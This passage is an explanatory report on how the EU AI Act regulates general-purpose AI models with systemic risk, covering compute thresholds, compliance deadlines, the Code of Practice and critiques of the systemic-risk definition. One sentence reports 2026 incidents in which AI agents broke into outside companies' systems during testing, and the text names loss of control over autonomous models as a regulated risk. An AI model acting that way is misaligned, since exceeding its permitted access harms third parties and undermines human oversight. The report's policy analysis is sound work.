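# Regulating General-Purpose AI as a Systemic Risk: Compliance Deadlines and Whether Law Can Keep Pace

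## What do "general-purpose AI", "systemic risk" and "compliance window" mean?

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks competently, and companies can build it into many different products. Since 2023, legislators in the European Union, and later in some US states, have placed extra duties on the developers of the most capable of these models, arguing that a failure in one could spread through a whole economy. The most comprehensive such law is the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of the argument about it concerns how long companies get to comply and whether a law can keep describing a technology that changes before the compliance deadlines arrive.

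### Models, systems and providers

AI models and AI systems are legally distinct, although people often use the terms interchangeably in everyday speech. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, suggest a workable way to distinguish them. A model consists of its parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and its architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses those numbers). A system is a model plus whatever else makes it usable, most importantly an interface that takes requests and returns results.

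Suppose a company trains a large language model and uses it in its own chatbot. It also sells access to a software firm, which builds the model into a program for sorting job applications, and to a bank, which builds it into a customer-service assistant. Three systems now use one model. The AI Act's rules for systems depend on what each system is for. Software that sorts CVs counts as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, and carries heavy obligations, while the main requirement for a chatbot is that people are told they are talking to a machine. The rules for the model apply whatever the bank or the software firm does with it.

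Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the provider of a model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether paid or free. A software firm that builds a system on someone else's model is the provider of that system, and the Act calls it a "downstream provider". For general-purpose models, the Act imposes duties only on the model's provider. According to the European Commission's online help desk for the Act, an employer that buys its staff licences for an existing model has no duty to check whether the model complies. A firm that retrains someone else's model can become a provider of a model itself, but the Commission interprets the Act as requiring a significant change. Its working test is whether the retraining used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

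The line between model and system is less clear than the example suggests. The Act defines an AI system and a general-purpose AI model but doesn't define an AI model itself. This gap is common. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and they counted 83 definitions of a system and related terms against 43 for a model. They describe a case in which the gap mattered. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority stopped ChatGPT from operating in Italy because of how OpenAI had collected personal data to train GPT-3.5, the model ChatGPT then used. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures to it. These changed the system, but any personal data that training had left in the model may well have stayed there.

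Under Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act, a "general-purpose" model must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and other firms must be able to integrate it into a variety of systems. The article gives no way to measure any of this, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, supplied a measure based on training compute in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

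Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. The total typically grows in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so it reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data.

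The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. It concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality, and it allows exceptions. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count as general-purpose even if its training took ten times that amount, and a model below the threshold does count if it is competent across a wide range of tasks.

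Developers also update their models frequently and often sell the result under a new name. The Commission counts all versions that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run (the long first stage of training, in which the model learns from a mass of text and other data) as one model, so a version with a new name may not legally be a new model. The Commission says it does this because it is currently hard to define a good boundary between changes that matter and changes that do not.

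### "High-impact capabilities" and "systemic risk"

The Act reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, or systemic-risk models. Their providers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks they pose, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The Commission's AI Office supervises all providers of general-purpose models. Two definitions determine which models count as systemic-risk models, and each contains a choice that causes problems later.

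Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison. A model has them if it is at least as capable as "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The definition refers only to the best models in existence, not to any particular task or level of danger, so the bar rises whenever a developer releases a better one. Under a literal reading, a model could lose its high-impact capabilities without changing, because its rivals had improved. The European Commission seems to accept this moving bar. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, ties the class to the most advanced models "at any given point in time". Since such comparisons are hard to make, the Act also presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, a threshold that stays fixed until it is amended.

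Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic only if it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach. It can also come from harm to public health, safety or security, to fundamental rights, or to society as a whole, if the harm has already happened or people could reasonably foresee it. The risk must also be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", the line of firms that runs from the developer to the bank, the software firm and their customers. If the model in the earlier example treats people with foreign names worse than others, the fault may appear in the hiring program, the bank's assistant and the chatbot at once, and neither the bank nor the software firm can fix it at its source. The Commission's own examples are broader and more serious: help with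 developing chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over models that act autonomously, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation.

The phrase "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it has a rather different meaning. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) trace it through the study of bank runs and the 2008 crisis. They quote a standard definition from the economists Kaufman and Scott, who describe it as the risk of breakdown in a whole system "as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". On this view, a bank failure is systemic because of the connections between banks. The AI Act instead locates the source of the risk in the capabilities of a single model. Hacker and colleagues object that this gets the idea backwards. They challenge the word "specific" in the Act's definition, because large-scale discrimination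 or confident false output can come from a mediocre model that is widely used.

The objection looks right as a reading of Article 3(65), but the Act partly answers it. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, the Commission can designate a model as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and the Commission has named reach as one reason a model short of the state of the art might qualify. The scientific panel, a body of independent experts, can prompt such a decision by sending the Commission a "qualified alert". The answer is only partial because equivalence is still measured against the most advanced models.

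### Two kinds of compliance window

A compliance window is the time a law gives a company to comply after some event. The term covers two quite different arrangements.

A phase-in period is the one-time gap between a law's adoption and the date its duties or penalties begin. It gives companies time to prepare and regulators time to write guidance. Providers of general-purpose models had about a year, from the Act's entry into force until their duties began on 2 August 2025. A company that releases its first model in 2027 will not get that year to prepare.

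A recurring deadline starts again with each new model or incident. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines explains that a provider must notify the Commission when its model passes the compute threshold, or when it learns that the model will, without delay and within two weeks at the latest. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before a large pre-training run starts, so the two weeks can end before the model is finished. An update under a new name does not by itself require a new notification, because the Commission treats all versions from one pre-training run as a single model.

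After a long phase-in period, the duties that take effect may suit an earlier generation of models. A recurring deadline can be too short for the work required, or so long that people are already using a model by the time the regulator receives its paperwork.

### The layers of EU rules

People who argue about whether "the AI Act" can keep up are usually talking about several instruments at once. Different bodies make them, only some are binding, and some are far easier to change than others. They are listed below, roughly from the slowest to change to the fastest.

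The AI Act is a European Union regulation, a law that binds directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, adopt regulations together on a proposal from the Commission. Most changes to the Act need the same full legislative procedure. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), known as the Omnibus, went through that procedure and has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

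A delegated act is also binding, but the Commission adopts it alone, and only on points that the regulation hands over, such as the compute threshold. The European Commission's *Article 97* page, which gives the amended text of the AI Act, sets out the procedure. The Commission must first consult experts from each member state. After adoption, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection from either one stops the delegated act. If both say early that they will not object, it can take effect sooner.

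A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standardisation organisations draft at the Commission's request. CEN and CENELEC lead this work for the AI Act, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. *Article 40* of the EU AI Act extends this presumption to general-purpose models.

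Commission guidelines set out how the Commission reads the law. They do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a provider that ignores them takes a considerable risk. The Commission can also issue guidelines quickly. It published those for general-purpose models on 18 July 2025, less than three months after opening its consultation on 22 April.

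A code of practice is more detailed still. The current Code of Practice for general-purpose models, dated July 2025, lists concrete measures by which a provider can show that it meets the Act's duties. Independent experts wrote it with contributions from many interested groups. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission says it will consider formal updates at least every two years, and may consider a rapid update, with the signatories' agreement, if large-scale irreversible harm is imminent.

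This ranking reflects how many institutions have to agree to a change, and actual speed can differ. Standards are the obvious exception, since the Commission cited their late arrival when it proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The two years between reviews of the Code are also much longer than the six months for which Parliament and the Council can delay a delegated act. Still, the instruments that are easiest to change generally bind least. An update to the Code can cover a new kind of model without a vote in Parliament, but a provider can decline to sign it.

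To prepare for a legal duty, companies need to know in advance whether and when it will apply to them. That requires fairly stable categories and reasonable notice of any change. But developers replace their leading models within months. After the Commission adopts a new compute threshold, the period for objections can last six months, and by then the models that prompted the change may no longer be the most advanced.

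## Why regulate the most capable general-purpose models separately from their uses?

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated uses of AI and had no chapter on general-purpose models. *Artificial intelligence act*, a European Parliamentary Research Service briefing on the bill, described a framework centred on "the specific utilisation of AI systems". The Commission wanted to ban some uses outright and allow a wide range of high-risk uses if the systems met certain requirements. A model with many possible uses had no obvious place in this scheme, since nobody could say in advance which category it belonged in.

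### How the chapter on models entered the Act

In comments that the Council of the EU (2021) collected from member states, Belgium asked whether the user, the developer or the supplier would have to remove or reduce a risk. It also asked whether the parties could settle this by contract, and warned that the user might then end up with all the responsibility.

In May 2022 the French government, then chairing the Council, put forward a text that defined general-purpose AI systems, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement* records that the Council's negotiating position of 6 December 2022 contained a new title for AI systems that can serve many different purposes. ChatGPT, which people usually credit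 with the category, had been released only six days earlier, after the French text had already defined it. The Council was still writing about systems, however, and not the models inside them.

In its June 2023 position, the European Parliament wanted to impose duties on "foundation models", then the common name for large models that other firms adapt to their own purposes. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* reported that by the autumn the negotiators had agreed on tiers, with stricter controls on data and risk for the most powerful models.

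France, Germany and Italy then broke with this in November 2023, circulating an informal paper that opposed a two-tier approach and favoured codes of conduct for all developers of foundation models. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* called it a U-turn. Parliament's officials walked out of a meeting over the change, according to Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023).

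The December 2023 deal between Parliament and the Council kept the two tiers. Under the Act as adopted, every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of systemic-risk models must also meet the heavier duties. Developers who publish their models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties, but the European Commission notes that this exemption does not cover systemic-risk models.

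### The reasons for putting duties on the model

Supporters of the chapter rely on several arguments, which support rather different laws.

One reason is that a fault in a model can reappear in every product that uses it. *Recital 101*, an explanatory paragraph of the Act reproduced on the European Commission's website, gives model providers "a particular role and responsibility" because so many downstream systems may rest on their models. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, add that the resulting failures may be correlated, since an attack that works against one product may also work against others built on the same or a similar model. They compare this with power cuts that bring down internet connections, which then cause further power cuts.

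Kolt and colleagues draw on other people's studies here and did not measure how far faults spread through real products. Some faults won't spread far, because the bank or software firm using the model can filter its output or limit what customers may ask. The argument is also about how widely firms use a model rather than how capable it is. A mediocre model in ten thousand products spreads a fault further than an excellent one in ten. Inherited faults are therefore a good reason for the paperwork the Act requires of every general-purpose provider, but a weaker reason for extra duties on the most capable models.

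Another argument is that only the developer can see and fix a fault in the model. A bank that rents access to a model over the internet cannot inspect its parameters or retrain it. LexisNexis' *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down* notes that the most successful companies have been making their models less open, which limits what downstream firms can influence. The regulator faced a similar limit in the Italian ChatGPT case, where new disclosures in the service did not change the underlying model.

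The claim is stronger for fixing problems than for noticing them. If a bank's AI assistant starts giving customers bad advice, the bank will probably hear of it first. CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre on regulation, argues that much of the relevant risk now arises from deployment choices. It accepts that making one firm primarily responsible before release may help avoid duplicated work. When unforeseen harms appear after release, it wants all firms in the chain to be accountable and to share what they know. The Commission has not settled how to divide the work, and describes the choice between measures for the model and measures for the system as an important question underlying the Code of Practice. Sun and colleagues expect practical difficulties as long as the law splits duties along a line it doesn't define.

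Anyone who downloads an open model can alter it, so the developer isn't the only one who can fix it. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. The Commission concludes that providers of systemic-risk models may have to assess and reduce the risks before an open release.

The third argument is that a large language model has no intended purpose. The Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on what the provider says the system is for, as Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*. The provider writes the intended purpose into the instructions, and the firm that uses the system must keep to it. The provider is responsible for that purpose and for other uses it could reasonably foresee. The accuracy the Act requires also varies with the purpose. The developer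 of a large language model could declare every use intended and face all the high-risk rules at once, or declare none and face no rules at all.

Legislators could have closed that gap without regulating models. In its 2022 text, the Council tried to do so with rules for general-purpose systems, and France, Germany and Italy still preferred that solution a year later.

Supervision is also easier when there are few firms to supervise. The Commission has said that "a handful of companies" develop systemic-risk models, and it estimated that training one large enough to meet the Act's compute threshold costs tens of millions of euros. An office in Brussels can follow a handful of developers, but not every firm that builds on their models. This is an administrative advantage, however, and doesn't show where the danger is. It will also shrink if the number of developers grows, which the Commission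 concedes may happen. And each developer still takes a lot of work to supervise, because somebody has to test a model that can perform thousands of tasks.

The last argument is that some harms would be too severe or too hard to reverse to address only after they occur. Kolt and colleagues compare this with responding to a pandemic. Border closures and lockdowns work best before a disease has spread, when governments know least about it. By the time the evidence improves, these measures achieve less. If a model helped someone make and release a pathogen, fining the developer would not undo the damage.

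This argument best explains why the heaviest duties fall on the most capable models, because their greater capability would make such help useful to an attacker. It is also the hardest to check against experience. The disasters it aims to prevent have mostly not happened, and a regulator cannot easily show that one would have happened without the rules.

### The four risks in the Code of Practice

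Hacker and colleagues describe a dispute during the drafting of the Code of Practice. Some participants wanted the Code to concentrate on extreme risks to society. Others wanted equal attention to harms that people may already be suffering, such as violations of fundamental rights, although covering those harms would have made providers' costs harder to predict.

Under the final text, providers who sign must assess four risks. The first is that a model might make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to develop or use. The second is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or stop a model. The third is cyber offence, where a model helps someone find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The fourth is harmful manipulation, where someone uses a model to change what people believe or do in ways that damage them or society.

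Besides the four named risks, the Code lists five broad types of risk (to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole), and providers must consider all of them when they look for further systemic risks. Hacker and colleagues doubt that this will achieve much in practice, because the Code focuses so clearly on the four. Their doubt seems reasonable. The drafters mostly followed the argument from severe harm, and the four named risks don't include a hiring bias that spreads from one model to many employers, which is one of the clearest examples of inheritance.

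### What the Act borrowed from finance and from platform law

In finance, systemic risk spreads between institutions. If one bank cannot pay its debts, its creditors can get into difficulty too, and worried savers can withdraw their money from sound banks. Hacker and colleagues trace the idea's entry into policy through a 1990 central bankers' report on interbank payments and a 1998 EU directive on payment systems. After the 2008 crash, the EU's 2010 regulation on its European Systemic Risk Board defined systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy.

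Faults in an AI model pass down into the products built on it, but they don't spread from one firm to another. A fault in the bank's chatbot does not cause one in the software firm's hiring program. A closer financial parallel would be many banks holding the same bad asset, so that a single shock hits them all together. That can also be ruinous, but it differs from a chain reaction in which one failure causes the next.

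The EU had already used the term "systemic risk" outside finance in the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. That law applies its systemic-risk duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. It does not define the term, but it lists four groups of harms that these companies must assess: illegal content; damage to fundamental rights; damage to elections, public debate and public security; and gender-based violence together with harm to public health, minors and people's well-being. Critics cited by Hacker and colleagues complain that such an open list leaves its meaning to political pressure and bargaining with the platforms.

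Hacker and colleagues nevertheless think that the platform law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. A platform with 50 million users keeps its duties even if a rival builds a better one, whereas the AI Act compares each model with the most advanced in existence. The AI Act also requires a significant impact on the EU market, which the platform law does not. If "market" is read narrowly, this requirement could exclude damage to an election or to someone's dignity, which may never show up in economic figures. They prefer a broad reading, which treats fundamental rights as part of the legal order that makes up the market, but they would rather delete the requirement.

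A user count would have been a poor basis for the AI Act's heavier tier because it measures how many people a service has already reached. A model that could guide someone through making a nerve agent is dangerous from its first day, even with very few users.

### The objection that the Act looks for the risk in the wrong place

Hacker and colleagues drew four criteria for systemic risk from definitions used in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. The damage is large in scale and scope. It includes collective harm, meaning that an institution or social function breaks down and the loss exceeds the sum of individual losses. It may be irreversible. And it arises in a complex, interconnected system, so failures cascade in ways nobody can fully predict.

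They then distinguish four levels at which AI could produce such a risk:

- A single model fails, and so do the many services that depend on it. A biased language model might distort hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time.
- Several models fail together. If investment firms use models with similar training data, the models may all sell at the same moment and deepen a fall in prices.
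- A model and a platform make each other's harms worse. The example here is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which produced sexual images of people without their consent on a large scale.
- A public or financial institution builds a model into its decisions. Police forces may send patrols wherever past records point and so entrench the bias in those records.

Only the first of these resembles the AI Act's account of systemic risk, and even in that case the harm depends on how many services use the model. Hacker and colleagues therefore think the Act contradicts decades of research on systemic risk by tying the risk to one model's capabilities.

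Their legal argument depends on the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities", which they think could mean three things. It could refer to kinds of risk that exist only in the most advanced models, but hardly any would qualify, since older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation. It could refer to a level of risk, in which case a risk would be systemic if it were markedly greater in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones. Or it could cover any risk from abilities that the most advanced models have, including ordinary abilities such as writing text.

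Hacker and colleagues prefer the last reading, but conclude that the one based on levels best fits the Act, the Code and the Commission's guidelines. That reading has the odd consequence that if an old model and a new one are equally likely to cause some widespread harm, the harm isn't systemic, however large it is, because the difference between the models is zero.

Hacker and colleagues use false output, or "hallucination", as their main test case. They cite a study that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor, GPT-4. Both models are now old, but the decline matters because an error that becomes rarer as models improve is hardly specific to the most capable ones. One could reply that better models make more convincing errors, so people act on them more often. Hacker and colleagues think this leaves only a narrow basis for treating hallucination as a systemic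 risk under the Act, although their own criteria would include it.

The paper concludes that large-scale discrimination meets the definition of systemic risk, although the studies it cites disagree on whether larger models are more biased. Part of its reasoning is that firms deploy the most advanced models most widely. That argument relies on the models' reach, which is the factor the paper says the Act neglects.

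They propose separating the definition of systemic risk from the choice of which models carry the heavy duties, which the Act combines. The law should define systemic risk broadly, without reference to the most advanced models. It should then state openly which models carry the heavy duties, using whatever limits are practical, such as training compute, test results, release date or company size.

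### How far the Act can be defended

Defenders can point to the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, which describes systemic risk much more broadly than the Act's definition does. Under the recital, systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and they include disruption of critical sectors, discriminatory content and an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting a whole city. Kolt and colleagues claim that the definition largely ignores cascades, but they quote it without its closing words on propagation across the value chain. Still, recitals aren't binding in the way articles are, so Recital 110 cannot remove the word "specific" from the definition in Article 3(65).

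A better defence is that legal duties must fall on someone, and no one owns the interconnection between systems. A legislator who is worried about it must still choose someone to test, report and repair, and the developer of a model on which thousands of products depend is an obvious choice. Financial regulators face the same problem, and international banking rules require extra capital from individual banks that supervisors consider systemically important, even though the danger lies in their connections to other banks. Hacker and colleagues accept much of this, agreeing that a legislator may limit the heavy duties to certain models in order to spare small firms, draw a clear line or save enforcement resources.

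The banking comparison also supports the critics' argument, because supervisors choose those banks partly by how closely other institutions are connected to them. The AI Act's compute presumption does not take such connections into account, and designating a model for its reach requires a separate decision each time.

For the Code's four risks, the emphasis on capability looks right. One user with one model's help in making a biological weapon can do immense harm, even if no other firms depend on that model. "Systemic" may be the wrong word for that danger, but the duty falls on the right company. Hacker and colleagues' objection is much stronger for ordinary errors in widely used models, and strongest for failures that several models share. Each provider has to assess its own model, but none is clearly responsible for what happens when its model and a competitor's make the same mistake at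 the same time.

### The case for regulating uses instead

France, Germany and Italy set out the rival view in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They held that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", and that the inherent risks lie in applications. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters, "We need to regulate the applications and not the technology" (quoted by DailyAI). The three countries wanted clear definitions, predictable law and lighter administrative burdens, so that European companies could compete. They also noted that EU law on data protection and online platforms already applied.

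For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation". Every developer would have to publish a model card, a document describing the model's capabilities and limits and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could introduce them if developers repeatedly broke the code on transparency and failed to correct the breaches. This would happen only after an observation period and an assessment of what had gone wrong.

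Their objection to tiers was also commercial. According to The Decoder, an earlier plan would have made the code binding only on the major providers, most of them American. The three governments feared that customers would then trust smaller European providers less. The developers Aleph Alpha, from Germany, and Mistral, from France, had pressed for lighter rules.

There are good reasons for this position. The same bias matters far more in a program that rejects job applicants than in one that suggests recipes, and a developer can't foresee every product that others will make with its model. The three governments were also right that the rules were "un-tested", because in 2023 no regulator had long experience of supervising such models.

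The case for regulating only uses is weakest on deliberate misuse. Rules on uses bind firms that sell or operate products for stated purposes. Someone who wants to build a weapon will not comply with them, and making the weapon is already a crime. The model's developer may be the only company able to stop the model from helping. Rules on uses also miss much of what people do with chatbots, since, as Hacker and colleagues point out, many typical applications of language models fall outside the Act's list of high-risk activities. Nor would such rules have covered the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during testing, because nobody had yet put those agents into a product.

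The three governments did not apply their principle consistently, since a compulsory model card with security test results is a rule about the model, whatever its use. They disagreed with Parliament mainly over tiers and penalties, and the final Act gave them part of what they wanted. Providers must document their models, a voluntary code sets out the details, and the AI Office could not fine anyone for the first year of the duties. That year ended in August 2026, so there is very little evidence yet on whether penalties make providers more careful than a code alone would.

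## How does the law decide which models carry systemic risk, and does the test stay accurate?

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as carrying systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as such. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a shortcut for judging capabilities, and a provider can contest the result. In practice, classification depends almost entirely on this threshold, because the Act gives no other figure that anyone could check.

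### From capabilities to a compute threshold

Article 51 of the EU AI Act calls for an evaluation using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. The Act names no benchmarks and leaves the European Commission to add them by delegated act. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission concluded that until it does so, a provider must notify it only if the model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP or if a company makes a very large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

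This leaves a gap in reporting just below the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and it performs as well as the best in the world. Because the legal criterion is capability, the model immediately counts as one with systemic risk, and its provider must meet all the heavier duties. Yet on the Commission's reading, the provider doesn't have to report it. The wording of Article 52 does cover any model that meets the capability condition, but without agreed benchmarks, a provider could reasonably claim it didn't know its model qualified.

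The drafters knew that compute was only a proxy for capability. *Recital 111* describes it as "one of the relevant approximations" when the Act entered into force. The recital calls for an "initial" threshold, which the European Commission should adjust as algorithms and hardware improve and supplement with benchmarks. Article 51 makes this a duty by stating that the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. But the article sets no date for a review and doesn't specify how outdated the threshold must be before a change is necessary.

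### How providers count training compute

For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the Commission accepts a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (the words and fragments of words in the training text). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

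Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the threshold. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* attributes the same figure to RTR, the Austrian regulator.

Providers can also estimate training compute from their hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed the chips achieved. One of the Commission's examples is a model that took 370,000 hours of processor time on chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At half the peak speed, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is enough to suggest a general-purpose model but only about one-fifteenth of the threshold for presuming high-impact capabilities.

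An estimate need only be accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would not bring Llama 3.1 below the threshold, but it could matter for a provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 in good faith, because the true figure might be almost 1.2 × 10^25.

The European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning after the main training run and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material written by an AI model. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data is publicly available. It doesn't have to count safety testing or failed experiments whose only benefit was what its staff learned. The Commission says this list may change because developers keep finding new ways to improve models.

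### Contesting the presumption, and designation from below

A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can contest the classification. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it must do so when it notifies the Commission, and must show that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics.

The burden of proof is on the provider. It can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details of the model's architecture, data and expected use of tools. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider at 1.1 × 10^25 presumably has a better chance than one at 10^26. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because it considers them part of what the provider must do about a risk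 the model still poses.

A provider's duties continue after it files an argument. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

This right makes a low threshold more tolerable. As the best models improve, the provider of a new model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP should find it easier to show that the model isn't among them. But the right applies at notification, and Article 52 has no equivalent for a model that was among the best when its provider notified the European Commission and has since fallen behind. The Commission has said that membership of the class "may change over time", without giving a procedure for removing older models.

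When the Commission designates a model below the threshold, it has to apply the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a compliance firm's copy of the text, lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the amount of compute, for which the Commission may substitute the cost, duration or energy use of training. The other criteria are the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy, its access to tools and its number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but meeting this criterion alone doesn't classify the model as carrying systemic risk.

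A designated provider owes the heavier duties from the moment the Commission informs it. It can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new and detailed reasons, and if the Commission refuses, it must wait another six months before asking again. A provider that should have notified the Commission but didn't owes the duties from the moment its model met the condition, and it may also be fined.

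The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Outsiders could use the list to check whether the threshold selects the models it should.

### When a company that modifies a model becomes its provider

The Commission's one-third rule for firms that retrain someone else's model uses the same measure. A firm retraining Llama 3.1 405B would become the provider of the modified model only if it used more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is already above the threshold for a systemic-risk model.

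If the firm doesn't know how much compute went into the original model and can't estimate it, the European Commission uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. So before the rule applies, a firm that knows the compute figure for Llama 3.1 can do almost four times as much retraining as a firm that doesn't.

A firm that becomes the provider of a modified systemic-risk model takes on the heavier duties and must notify the Commission. Its basic documentation needs to cover only the modification. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach a third of the original model's training compute, and calls the rule primarily forward-looking.

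The rule works badly for dangerous changes that need little compute. Someone can strip the safeguards from an open model with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it. The Commission could still treat that person as a provider, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But the justification for the rule in the guidelines is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of very large modifications. That suggests the original provider is expected to plan for smaller ones, including the removal of its safeguards.

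### Why the number becomes outdated in two directions

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, has estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. In 2023, 10^25 FLOP was close to the largest amount anyone had used. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that level. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were expected to pass it in the following months. Epoch AI has counted at least 201 models, and possibly another 126, above the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

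Developers also learn to get the same results from less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, matching the performance of a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP three years later.

The table applies both rates to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP set in 2023. The figures are projections from the trends, not measurements of particular models.

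| Year | Threshold that follows the largest training runs (5 times higher each year) | Threshold that follows 2023's best capabilities (3 times lower each year) | Threshold in the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2024 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| 2025 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^25 |

The efficiency estimate is very uncertain. The time it takes for the required compute to halve has a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months in Ho and colleagues' paper. Over three years, the compute needed to match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 FLOP would fall to about 7 × 10^22 FLOP at the fastest rate and 1.7 × 10^24 at the slowest, a 25-fold difference. The estimate is also based on how well models published between 2012 and 2023 predicted text, so it doesn't directly measure how much compute a developer needs to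 reproduce a more specific ability, such as finding flaws in software. Even at the slowest rate, though, the 2026 equivalent would be well below the Act's threshold.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what the class is for. Under the Act's own definition, it should rise with the frontier, and a cheap copy of a 2023 model is rightly left out because better models now exist. But a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become safer when a rival releases a better one. If the class is meant to cover models with that kind of capability, the threshold should fall. No single compute threshold can serve both purposes, and the two columns of the table already differ by more than a factor of 3,000 by 2026.

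The definition is a reason to raise the threshold, while the severe harms in the Code of Practice are a reason to lower it, at least until society has adapted to a given capability. Much of the debate treats the threshold as out of date for only one of these reasons.

### Reinforcement learning, distillation and compute at run time

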